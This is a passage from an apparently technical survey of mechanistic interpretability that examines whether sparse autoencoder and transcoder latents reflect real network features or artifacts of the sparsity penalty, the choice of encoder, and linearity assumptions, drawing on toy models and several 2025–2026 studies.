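2. Run it again, but subtract what layer 5 wrote along the latent's direction from the input to the layer 9 MLP. Leave it in the residual stream for everything else.
3. Record the output of the layer 9 MLP along the same direction and compare it with the first run.
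4. Repeat the test with a random direction of the same length, to see how much any disturbance of this size changes the output.

If layer 9 still writes the same thing, the two layers work in parallel and a single latent is a fair description. If its contribution disappears, layer 9 depends on what layer 5 wrote. In the XOR network, hiding e and g from the second layer reduces i from 1 to 0. If i came straight from the inputs, as the CLT represents it, it would have stayed at 1.

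When a contribution disappears, layer 9 may still be either amplifying the same feature, as with the Copenhagen latents, or using it to compute a new one. Lange and colleagues suggest comparing directions. They would count what layer 5 writes as a distinct intermediate feature if it is nearly at right angles to what layer 9 writes. But crosscoder latents often change direction from layer to layer while remaining active on the same inputs, so a new direction alone doesn't prove there is a new feature.

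It is safer to also compare the inputs on which the early and late features are active. In the XOR network, e and i are each active on 4 of the 16 inputs but have only 2 in common, so the intermediate result is not an early copy of the output. If the early and late features were always active on the same inputs, merging them would lose much less.

The test would need more care in a language model, where layer 9 may receive the same information from layers 6 to 8 or through attention. Blocking a single connection might then change nothing even if the computation has several steps. A latent that writes to nine layers has 36 pairs of layers to check, and some steps may appear only when the researcher blocks several connections at once. It would make sense to begin with the few latents an explanation depends on, such as those that connect the text of the MIT License directly to "sell".

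Limiting how many layers a latent can write to would reduce the problem in advance, and Lange and colleagues suggest a limit of about five. In an 80-layer model, this would also reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400. But a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers, and features that really persist for longer would again need several latents.

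## Whether sparse features come from the model or from the sparsity penalty

SAE training rewards or enforces sparsity, so sparse latents alone are weak evidence that the network itself has sparse features. Researchers can learn more by running the SAE on cases where they already know the mechanism or the features. They can also randomize part of the network, or part of the SAE, and check which results still appear.

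### A known mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on a single input. Most inputs are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds the right mechanism, with one latent for the positive values of each input and one for the negative values.

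Olah then made one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), a recurring part of the training data, at a rate of about 5%. The network has no special treatment for p. Three of its neurons are active, and each produces one output. But the transcoder learned an additional latent that responds to p as a whole and writes all three outputs at once. The simplest latent of this kind computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

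and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. It equals 1 at p and 0 whenever one of the three inputs is zero. The transcoder's ordinary latents for these inputs also shifted so that they were inactive on p. The output at p is the same as before, but it now takes one active latent instead of three.

A latent for a whole repeated example forms only when there is both repetition in the training data and pressure toward sparsity. In Olah's experiments, the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined whether such a latent formed. The latent therefore comes from the training data and the penalty, and nothing in the network corresponds to it. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses. A language model may have memorized one of them, in which case a latent for the whole passage would be correct, but the latent's existence doesn't show whether the model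 memorized the passage.

The error would be less serious for an SAE, because a latent for p would still correctly describe what the activation contains. A transcoder latent is meant to describe how the network computes its output, and this one predicts the wrong outputs for inputs near p. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), while the transcoder's become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

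### Jacobian matching

The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the relevant parts of the two Jacobians are:

| | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah proposed adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's loss. In this example the squared difference is 6, because each of the six entries off the diagonal contributes 1. Computing the full Jacobians for a large layer would take a lot of computation, so the method multiplies both by the same random vector and uses the squared difference between the results, which equals the full penalty on average. If each entry of the vector is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the squared difference in this example is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise,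 for an average of 6.

With this penalty, the latent for p disappeared, although the latents for its three inputs remained slightly rotated. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and notes two problems. One is that a transcoder can lower the penalty by using latents with large weights and very negative offsets. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the L1 penalty, but they strongly affect the Jacobian. The tanh penalty reduces this problem.

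An exact match may also be undesirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one large component for it and about nine small ones that exist only because the neurons are shared. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would be modeling interference. Matching the network at the training points also doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere.

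*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies the same idea to six public transcoders for three sizes of the language model Gemma 3. In late layers, the transcoders' Jacobians matched the network's less well than those of a simpler baseline that uses a sparse set of the MLP's own neurons, with cosine similarity 0.1 to 0.2 lower. Transcoder latents that correspond to single neurons accounted for almost all of the match, and the remaining latents reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in most layers.

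This is evidence against reading those remaining latents as steps in the layer's computation. It isn't conclusive, because some of the baseline's advantage may come from reproducing the interference that Olah would rather leave out.

### Known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations entirely from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them in each activation. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of latents and average L0.

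When all the features were equally common, three of the sparse autoencoder types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the more realistic version, some features were active on about one activation in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

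An SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct well because some features are active far more often than others. In this data, the most frequent 8% of features supply about 55% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% supply about 99%. The features TopK missed were hardly ever active, so missing them did little harm to reconstruction, but a safety researcher might be looking for one of those rare features.

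TopK's near-perfect result with equal frequencies also shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features, so the other three failures are due to the tools. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because a strict limit on every activation leaves training less room for alternative solutions. That limit is slightly wrong for this data, because the number of active features varies, usually between about 15 and 25.

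### Why the tests with known features disagree

Other researchers have found both better and worse recovery with an L1 penalty. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recovered nearly all of 512 artificial features when they chose the penalty well and gave the SAE enough latents. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data with 256 features, and none recovered all 256.

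Part of the disagreement may come from how crowded the spaces are. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n. If k features of similar strength are active, the interference along any one feature's direction is about √(k/n) times that feature's own strength.

| Features | Dimensions (n) | Active at once (k) | Unwanted signal, √(k/n) | SAE type | Features recovered |
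|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | L1 | Nearly all |
| 256 | 64 | Up to 8 | Up to 0.35 | L1 | 0–4% on average |
| 3,200, equally common | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | BatchTopK | 0.1% |
| 3,200, equally common | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK | 99.9% |

If Gemma 2 2B had 160 active features in its 2,304 dimensions, the unwanted signal would be about 0.26, which is between the values for the successful test and the failed ones. The artificial tests may therefore be harder than the real problem in this respect, but they are easier in another, because Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent and real features are correlated. Crowding also isn't the whole explanation, because the two SAE types in the last two rows performed differently on the same data.

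Unexpectedly, Plascencia's SAEs also failed to learn a sparse description of the data despite the L1 penalty, although one existed. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features (counting even very weak activations). Raising the penalty to the highest value tested shrank the activations but did not make fewer latents active. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and none of 3,300 further SAEs trained with a more usual method fully recovered the features. Full recovery was a strict criterion, however, since every feature needed its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95.

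In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a large artificial dataset with correlated, hierarchical features to make such tests more realistic. They call it a lower bound because an SAE that fails on data made entirely of linear features is unlikely to work on a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types of SAE on it, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the sparsity. For the others it was 0.31 to 0.50, although they explained 77–89% of the variance.

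The same mismatch appears in the trained network from *Sparse Transformer*, whose MLP outputs are sums of known vectors. The SAE's reconstruction error was below 4%, but its directions were often far from the true ones.

A latent can match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that the network can store two features in opposite directions. If a researcher ignores the sign of the similarity, a latent that responds to one feature will also count as a match for the other. Such a latent is useless for monitoring the second feature, although adding or subtracting its direction can still steer that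 feature.

Tests with known features show that sparse latents and good reconstruction don't guarantee correct features. These tests can't measure how often SAEs are wrong about a language model, because nobody knows the model's true features.

### A wrong L0

The penalty can also distort features that are easy to recover. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. The first is active alone on 40% of inputs, the second alone on another 40%, and both together on the remaining 20%. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If its latents have the correct directions, it reconstructs inputs with one active feature exactly and misses one feature on the other 20%, for an average squared error of 0.20.

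If each direction turns toward the other by 13 degrees, the SAE does slightly worse on single features but much better on pairs, and the error drops to about 0.15. Training therefore favors the wrong directions. Each latent contains part of both features, and the cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.45 instead of 0.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this effect in larger examples. In one, an SAE started at the correct solution for five features, with an average of two active at a time, but its L0 was set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution. Each latent mixed in a positive amount of the features that tended to occur with its own feature, and a negative amount of those that tended not to. In real text, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

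In another example, with 50 features and an average of 11 active, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Researchers who compare SAEs in the usual way, by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity, would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct directions are not even a local minimum of the error.

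An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents stay correct. An SAE that starts with too high a limit can recover if the limit comes down during training, whereas one that starts with too low a limit keeps many of its incorrect latents.

Since mixing makes latents more similar, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for the right L0 by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. In their artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. It had a clear minimum in SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B, but was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In both models, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers trained on a small set of latents were also best at identifying concepts around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public SAEs are too sparse.

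They recommend using the measure to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. The measure agrees with a separate test on labeled concepts, so it reflects more than a preference for tidy geometry.

### A penalty that selects the simpler part of a signal

Even with the correct dictionary, an L1 penalty can keep one part of a real signal and discard another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) considered text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", along with content that varies greatly between examples.

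Suppose the cue has strength 1 along one direction, and the varying content has the same total squared strength spread over 1,000 perpendicular directions. With λ = 0.2, the L1 penalty subtracts 0.1 from the strength along each direction and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its squared strength. The content has a typical strength of only 0.03 along each direction, so less than 0.2% of its squared strength remains. An SAE feature that detects the word "wait" could therefore be mistaken for a reasoning feature.

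Ma and colleagues looked for reasoning features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning text and other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each latent into text without reasoning. The inserted words activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. None of the latents they examined met their criteria for a reasoning feature.

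These results are evidence against labeling the features "reasoning", but a network may well have its own feature for the word "wait". The theorem also treats the varying part of reasoning as random noise, which is a strong simplification. If reasoning had a compact representation of its own, the penalty should not suppress it.

### Randomizing the network

Heap and colleagues used random networks as null models for the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream of the trained models and four alternatives:

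- a network with random weights, where each weight matrix keeps its original mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- the network as it was before any training
- a control that uses the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appears

Interpretability was scored using a language model, which first described 100 latents from each SAE. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether these were the tokens that activated the latent.

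On Pythia 6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores followed a broadly similar pattern. At the smallest model size, random networks scored relatively low on interpretability. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use such scores to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

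The control's SAEs had the same sparsity limit but did not produce interpretable latents, so sparsity alone isn't enough to produce them. The activations also need to contain consistent information about the tokens. Random networks contain this information because the same word always enters as the same vector.

### Whether random networks have real structure

An SAE on a random network may be finding something real, a possibility Heap and colleagues raise themselves. If an activation x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse strengths z unchanged. Token identity is about as sparse as a feature can be, since each position has exactly one token out of tens of thousands.

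Heap and colleagues also found that random networks can increase apparent sparsity. They passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and measured how well SAEs could reconstruct the output at each level of sparsity. The output from Gaussian noise was almost as easy to describe sparsely as the output from sparse input. Some of the sparsity in a language model's activations could therefore come from its architecture.

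The reply is right that these latents need not be artifacts of the SAE, but it does not help a researcher who wants to use them as evidence of what the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the latents respond to. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activation distribution over tokens. A latent active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise.

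For example, a latent at layer 12 of an untrained network is active on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In the trained network, a latent at layer 8 is active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Both networks had latents that were active on many different tokens (high entropy), but only the trained network had some that were also easy to describe.

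This is preliminary evidence that SAEs find some learned features, but entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness. A latent for all words that begin with a capital letter would also have high entropy. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, which found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts need not be sparse in the input, so a random network may have less to pass along.

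### Randomizing the tool

Instead of changing the network, Korznikov and colleagues kept its real activations and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random decoder directions that never change, but its encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. Only the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
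- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that may change during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Korznikov and colleagues measured explained variance, interpretability, probing accuracy and editing success. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and predict from the description which passages would activate it. For probing, they chose the single latent that best identified a concept, such as a person's profession, and measured its accuracy. For editing, they swapped latent activations between two inputs to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving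 the others.

With BatchTopK, the soft-frozen SAE came close to the fully trained one. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE, and scored 0.88 on interpretability (against 0.90), 0.66 on probing (against 0.72) and 0.73 on editing (against 0.72). The paper's summary gives a smaller gap for probing, 0.69 to 0.72, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder.

### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

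A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn up to 37 degrees, which is a large change in a space with 2,304 dimensions. A random direction r is almost perpendicular to any given feature's direction t, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. The direction 0.8r + 0.6t stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature, about 29 times the typical value.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation is correct for an exact match, but a latent can be useful without one. The encoder is also unconstrained, so a latent can learn to activate on exactly the right inputs.

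They repeated the experiment with tighter limits and found that even a small turn contributes a lot. The second column gives the similarity a latent could reach with a direction perpendicular to its starting point.

| Allowed turn | Possible similarity | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
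| 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Any | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A turn of 18 degrees accounts for more than half of the difference in explained variance between fixed random directions and full training, and for most of the difference in editing. The soft-frozen decoder has therefore learned a good deal, so its scores are weak evidence that an SAE without learned features would do as well.

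In ordinary training of a JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the steps and about 0.86 by the end. At the 5% point, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. A trained latent may therefore point partly toward a feature and partly in an arbitrary direction left over from the start. This would fit the finding that SAEs with different seeds often learn different directions.

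### The stricter baselines

The fully frozen versions did worse:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder in this table has a small advantage over the one in the previous table. Its directions are random, but Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they reflect the overall shape of the data.

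The scores look closer than they are because the baseline is about 0.5, not zero. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on editing because it would preserve every other fact. In one setting on Llama 3 8B, a frozen SAE that explained none of the variance still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table keeps 87% of the fully trained SAE's probing score but only about a quarter of its editing score. The frozen encoder keeps a little over 60% of each.

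This pattern makes sense because probing depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, while editing also depends on the direction the latent writes. The frozen encoder is therefore the relevant null model for probing and interpretability. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The difference is substantial, but it is striking that random encoder weights produce so many describable latents. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one.

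Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the two were equal. A wrong L0 is unlikely to explain the close scores, since the frozen decoder also matched full training on probing at an L0 of 225.

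Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs, which is a fair reading of their evidence. A probing score of 0.72 means little when random directions score 0.69, but learned directions explain clearly more variance than random ones, so learning them does achieve something. The study did not include transcoders or crosscoders, but the same experiments could be run on them.

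Random baselines show how well a tool can score without learning, but not how well a perfect tool would score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data to compare SAEs that have random weights or shuffled decoder directions with a "perfect oracle" that has the true directions and exact activations. A benchmark that can't rank the oracle above those SAEs cannot measure whether an SAE has found the right features.

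### A test that sparsity could fail

To test whether sparsity comes from the network, researchers could compare how much accuracy an SAE loses as they lower L0 on real activations and on null models. One null model is Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations but no sparse features. Another is activations from a network with random weights, which keep whatever sparsity comes from the text and the architecture.

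Suppose that 50 active latents leave 20% of the variance unexplained for the trained network and 35% for its Gaussian counterpart. This 15-point gap would show that the trained network's activations have structure that suits a sparse description. If the random network had the same gap from its own Gaussian counterpart, training would have added no measurable sparse structure. If its gap were only 5 points, much of the sparse structure would come from training.

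Heap and colleagues ran the Gaussian half of this comparison on word vectors, which are learned representations of single words. SAEs represented word vectors more sparsely than Gaussian data with the same mean and variance, but the gap was smaller than for artificial data made from sparse features. Word vectors therefore seem to have some sparse structure of their own, although less than the artificial data.

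Researchers could also check whether SAEs settle at the same L0 when the sparsity penalty changes. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. If SAEs on a trained network also settled at one L0, and SAEs on the two null models did not, that L0 would probably reflect the network. Researchers would first need to confirm that the method works on a network with known sparsity, such as the sparse transformer in which exactly eight neurons per MLP are active.

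A positive result would show that the network's activations are sparse in some set of directions, but the SAE might still return the wrong directions, as it did in that sparse transformer. To show that a particular latent comes from the network and not from the sparsity penalty, researchers would also need to find that it recurs across seeds and that changing it in the network has effects the SAE's training did not reward.

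## Whether features are linear directions of the kind the tools assume

Even if a network's features are sparse, they may not be directions. The word "linear" covers three separate claims about features:

- They add up, so an activation is the sum of what each active feature contributes.
- Each is one-dimensional, so its contribution always points the same way and only the length varies.
- Each is linearly separable, so a flat boundary can divide the activations that contain it from all the others.

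An SAE's decoder assumes that features are one-dimensional and add up. Many encoders also need features to be linearly separable, which those two assumptions don't guarantee. For example, suppose the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the SAE example in the first section, and only one is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) crosses the third direction at a strength of about 0.71. To detect only the third feature, a flat boundary must have (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its other side. The line between them is then on that side too, so the boundary can detect the third feature only at strengths above about 0.71.

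Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* exactly when ReLU latents can isolate a concept, which they define as a set of activations. For a single latent, the convex hull of the concept's points (the smallest convex region containing them) must not touch the convex hull of all the other points. For a group of latents that must all be active together, it is enough that no other point lies in or right next to the concept's convex hull.

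For example, suppose the days of the week are seven evenly spaced points on a circle. One latent can isolate "Saturday or Sunday", but "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" takes three. No group of latents can isolate a concept that applies at strengths of 1 and 3 along a direction but not at 2, because the point at 2 lies between the other two. These results show what latents could isolate, but not whether training finds those latents.

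### What each encoder can respond to

In Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, the encoder is the part of an SAE that determines which concepts it can find. It first computes a score for each latent, v = Wx + b. It then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in an allowed set:

activations = the list π in the set S that minimizes ‖π − v‖²

For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers, and for TopK, only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU is a sum of two such projections, a shifted ReLU and a step function whose allowed values are 0 and 1. ReLU turns the scores (3, −1, 2) into (3, 0, 2). TopK with k = 1 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 2.5 both turn them into (3, 0, 0).

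The choice of S limits a latent's receptive field, which is the region of activations where it is active. A ReLU latent is active where wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0, and a JumpReLU latent is active where wᵢ · x + bᵢ exceeds its threshold. In both cases, the receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore respond to a concept and nothing else only if the concept is linearly separable.

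A TopK latent must also have one of the k highest scores. Without offsets, latent i scores higher than latent j wherever (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x > 0, and doubling x doesn't change which scores higher. The latent's receptive field is therefore a set of pyramids that meet at the origin. It can distinguish concepts by their direction but not by their distance from the origin. Because k is the same for every activation, TopK also works best if all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions. BatchTopK relaxes this requirement.

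### Experiments with clusters

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on points in a plane. They placed six clusters 60 degrees apart, alternating between distances of 1 and 3 from the center. The outer three form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the center, so the inner three lie inside it and no straight line can isolate any of them. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with a perfect F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster, but no latent scored above 0.5 for an inner one. TopK did about equally well on both kinds of cluster, though not very well on either. All the SAEs ended training with similar reconstruction errors, so comparing those errors would not reveal the difference.

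In this experiment, each cluster counts as a concept. In some settings, TopK used two latents as perpendicular axes, which is a good way to describe points in a plane. This result is a failure only if the SAE should find the clusters.

Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions, and in most settings they reached 80% for nearly all the clusters. A researcher using TopK would have to choose a k that gives too few latents to some concepts or too many to others.

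Results on real activations were similar. In a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar, parts of speech differed in dimension and in how well ReLU and JumpReLU latents could isolate them. In the image model DINOv2, the F1 scores of these two encoders also varied widely across ten kinds of object.

### Distance instead of a flat boundary

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without these limits, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder (SpaDE). Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and its score is −λ times the squared distance from the input activation to that point. The latents' activations are the nonnegative numbers adding up to 1 that are closest to these scores. For example, with λ = 1, three latents with squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 2.0 have activations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Each latent responds to a region around its prototype, and the number of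 active latents can vary.

SpaDE had latents with an F1 score of 1 for the inner and outer clusters and for the parts of speech. On DINOv2, it had the highest scores for all ten kinds of object, with a perfect score for four. The comparison on the grammar was fairly generous to the other SAEs, because the researchers reported each one's best result from a range of settings but ran SpaDE with settings from the artificial data.

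However, all these concepts are mutually exclusive. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, and each image has one label. SpaDE assumes that concepts lie apart, which is a poor fit for features that add together. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and SpaDE has a prototype at each of these points and another at (1, 1). When both features are present at strength 1, the activation is (1, 1). With λ = 1, the latent for the combination is then active and the latents for the individual features are off. Ten features that combine freely have 1,024 combinations, so a latent for each combination would soon become impractical.

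Hindupur and colleagues proved that a code whose entries add up to 1 can represent any sparse sum, after rescaling the data and adding a decoder direction of zero. The proof does not show that an encoder based on distance would find this code. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting a tool to assumptions about the data, rather than as the best SAE for every case.

### Features that lie on curves

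In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that features add up, but not that each has one dimension. In their model, an activation is a sum of points from several manifolds, which are smooth, low-dimensional shapes such as curves and surfaces. They describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

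Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues later found similar shapes for ages, temperatures, colors and years at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B by changing one value at a time in an otherwise fixed sentence. When they gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the related output tokens changed smoothly.

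This shows that the network uses these positions, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses the curve. A network's output is a continuous function of its activations, so the probabilities should change without jumps along almost any path. A more informative test would move the activations from Monday to Thursday by two routes, one along the circle and one straight across it. If the curve matters, only the route along the circle should make Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer.

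A circle doesn't prevent an SAE from reconstructing well. A day at angle θ has the activation

x = cos θ · d₁ + sin θ · d₂

so four latents, for d₁, −d₁, d₂ and −d₂, can reconstruct every day exactly with at most two active at once. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole shape. None of the four latents means a particular day. An SAE with seven latents could instead give each day its own, with only one active at a time, which the researchers call shattering. A sparsity limit favors shattering if there are enough latents. In between is dilution, where many overlapping latents respond to parts of the shape and no small group accounts for all of it.

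On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing the shapes when k, the number of active latents, was near 4. A smaller k broke the shapes into pieces, and a larger k spread them over redundant latents. The tests on Llama used five types of SAE with 64 to 256 active latents, and included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. These SAEs also spread the shapes over many latents. The variance explained kept rising as latents were added to a group, and leveled off only when the group was much larger than the shape's dimension.

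For the years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years with the same last digit and others that represented the decade. For the days, the boundaries between latents were flat in SAEs with an L1 penalty, while TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted. The shape of these boundaries therefore comes from the type of SAE used. Latents can also tile a shape in many equally good ways, which may be one reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

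### Noticing a broken-up shape

Someone who reads latents one at a time might see a latent for Monday and another for Tuesday, each with a clear description, and never notice the circle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of latents by fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. With sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

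exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent is active. Jᵢⱼ measures whether two latents tend to be active together once the model has accounted for all the others. Capture should give mostly positive values within a group, shattering strongly negative ones, and dilution a mixture.

In a small test with three latents each for colors, days and temperatures, the Ising values separated the three groups clearly. A simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, did too. Cosine similarity between decoder directions did not, because latents for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions even though they belong to the same shape. The Ising method also found a group for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text, which the researchers had not been looking for.

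A strongly negative Jᵢⱼ doesn't prove that a shape exists. Latents for French and Japanese would rarely be active together even if no curve connected them. The latents for years offer better evidence, because their activity rises and falls gradually and overlaps between neighboring years. Bhalla and colleagues consider such searches a workaround until researchers have tools that look for whole shapes directly.

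### A theory of atomic features

One can also assume that features are directions, work out what SAEs should then find, and check. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from a stricter form of the linear representation hypothesis. It postulates that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of M fixed directions, a₁ to a_M. The weights are never negative, and at most K are positive for any input. The directions must also satisfy ‖v₁a₁ + … + v_M a_M‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This is a stronger form of the spark condition, and it makes the weights unique for each activation. Computing them may require nonlinear operations, so the postulate doesn't require features to be linearly separable.

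The researchers call the directions atoms because of their uniqueness theorem. The theorem assumes that every set of K features occurs together, with sufficiently varied strengths, and that some other dictionary also describes every activation exactly. The other dictionary cannot do so with fewer than K latents per activation. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K latents for some activation. If it has exactly M directions and uses K at a time, it is the original dictionary in a different order.

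To prove the part about 2K, Peng and colleagues write each atom as a combination of the other dictionary's directions. If that dictionary never needs 2K latents, they can pair each atom with a different direction that helps to build it, so the dictionary must have at least M directions. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked the results in the proof language Lean.

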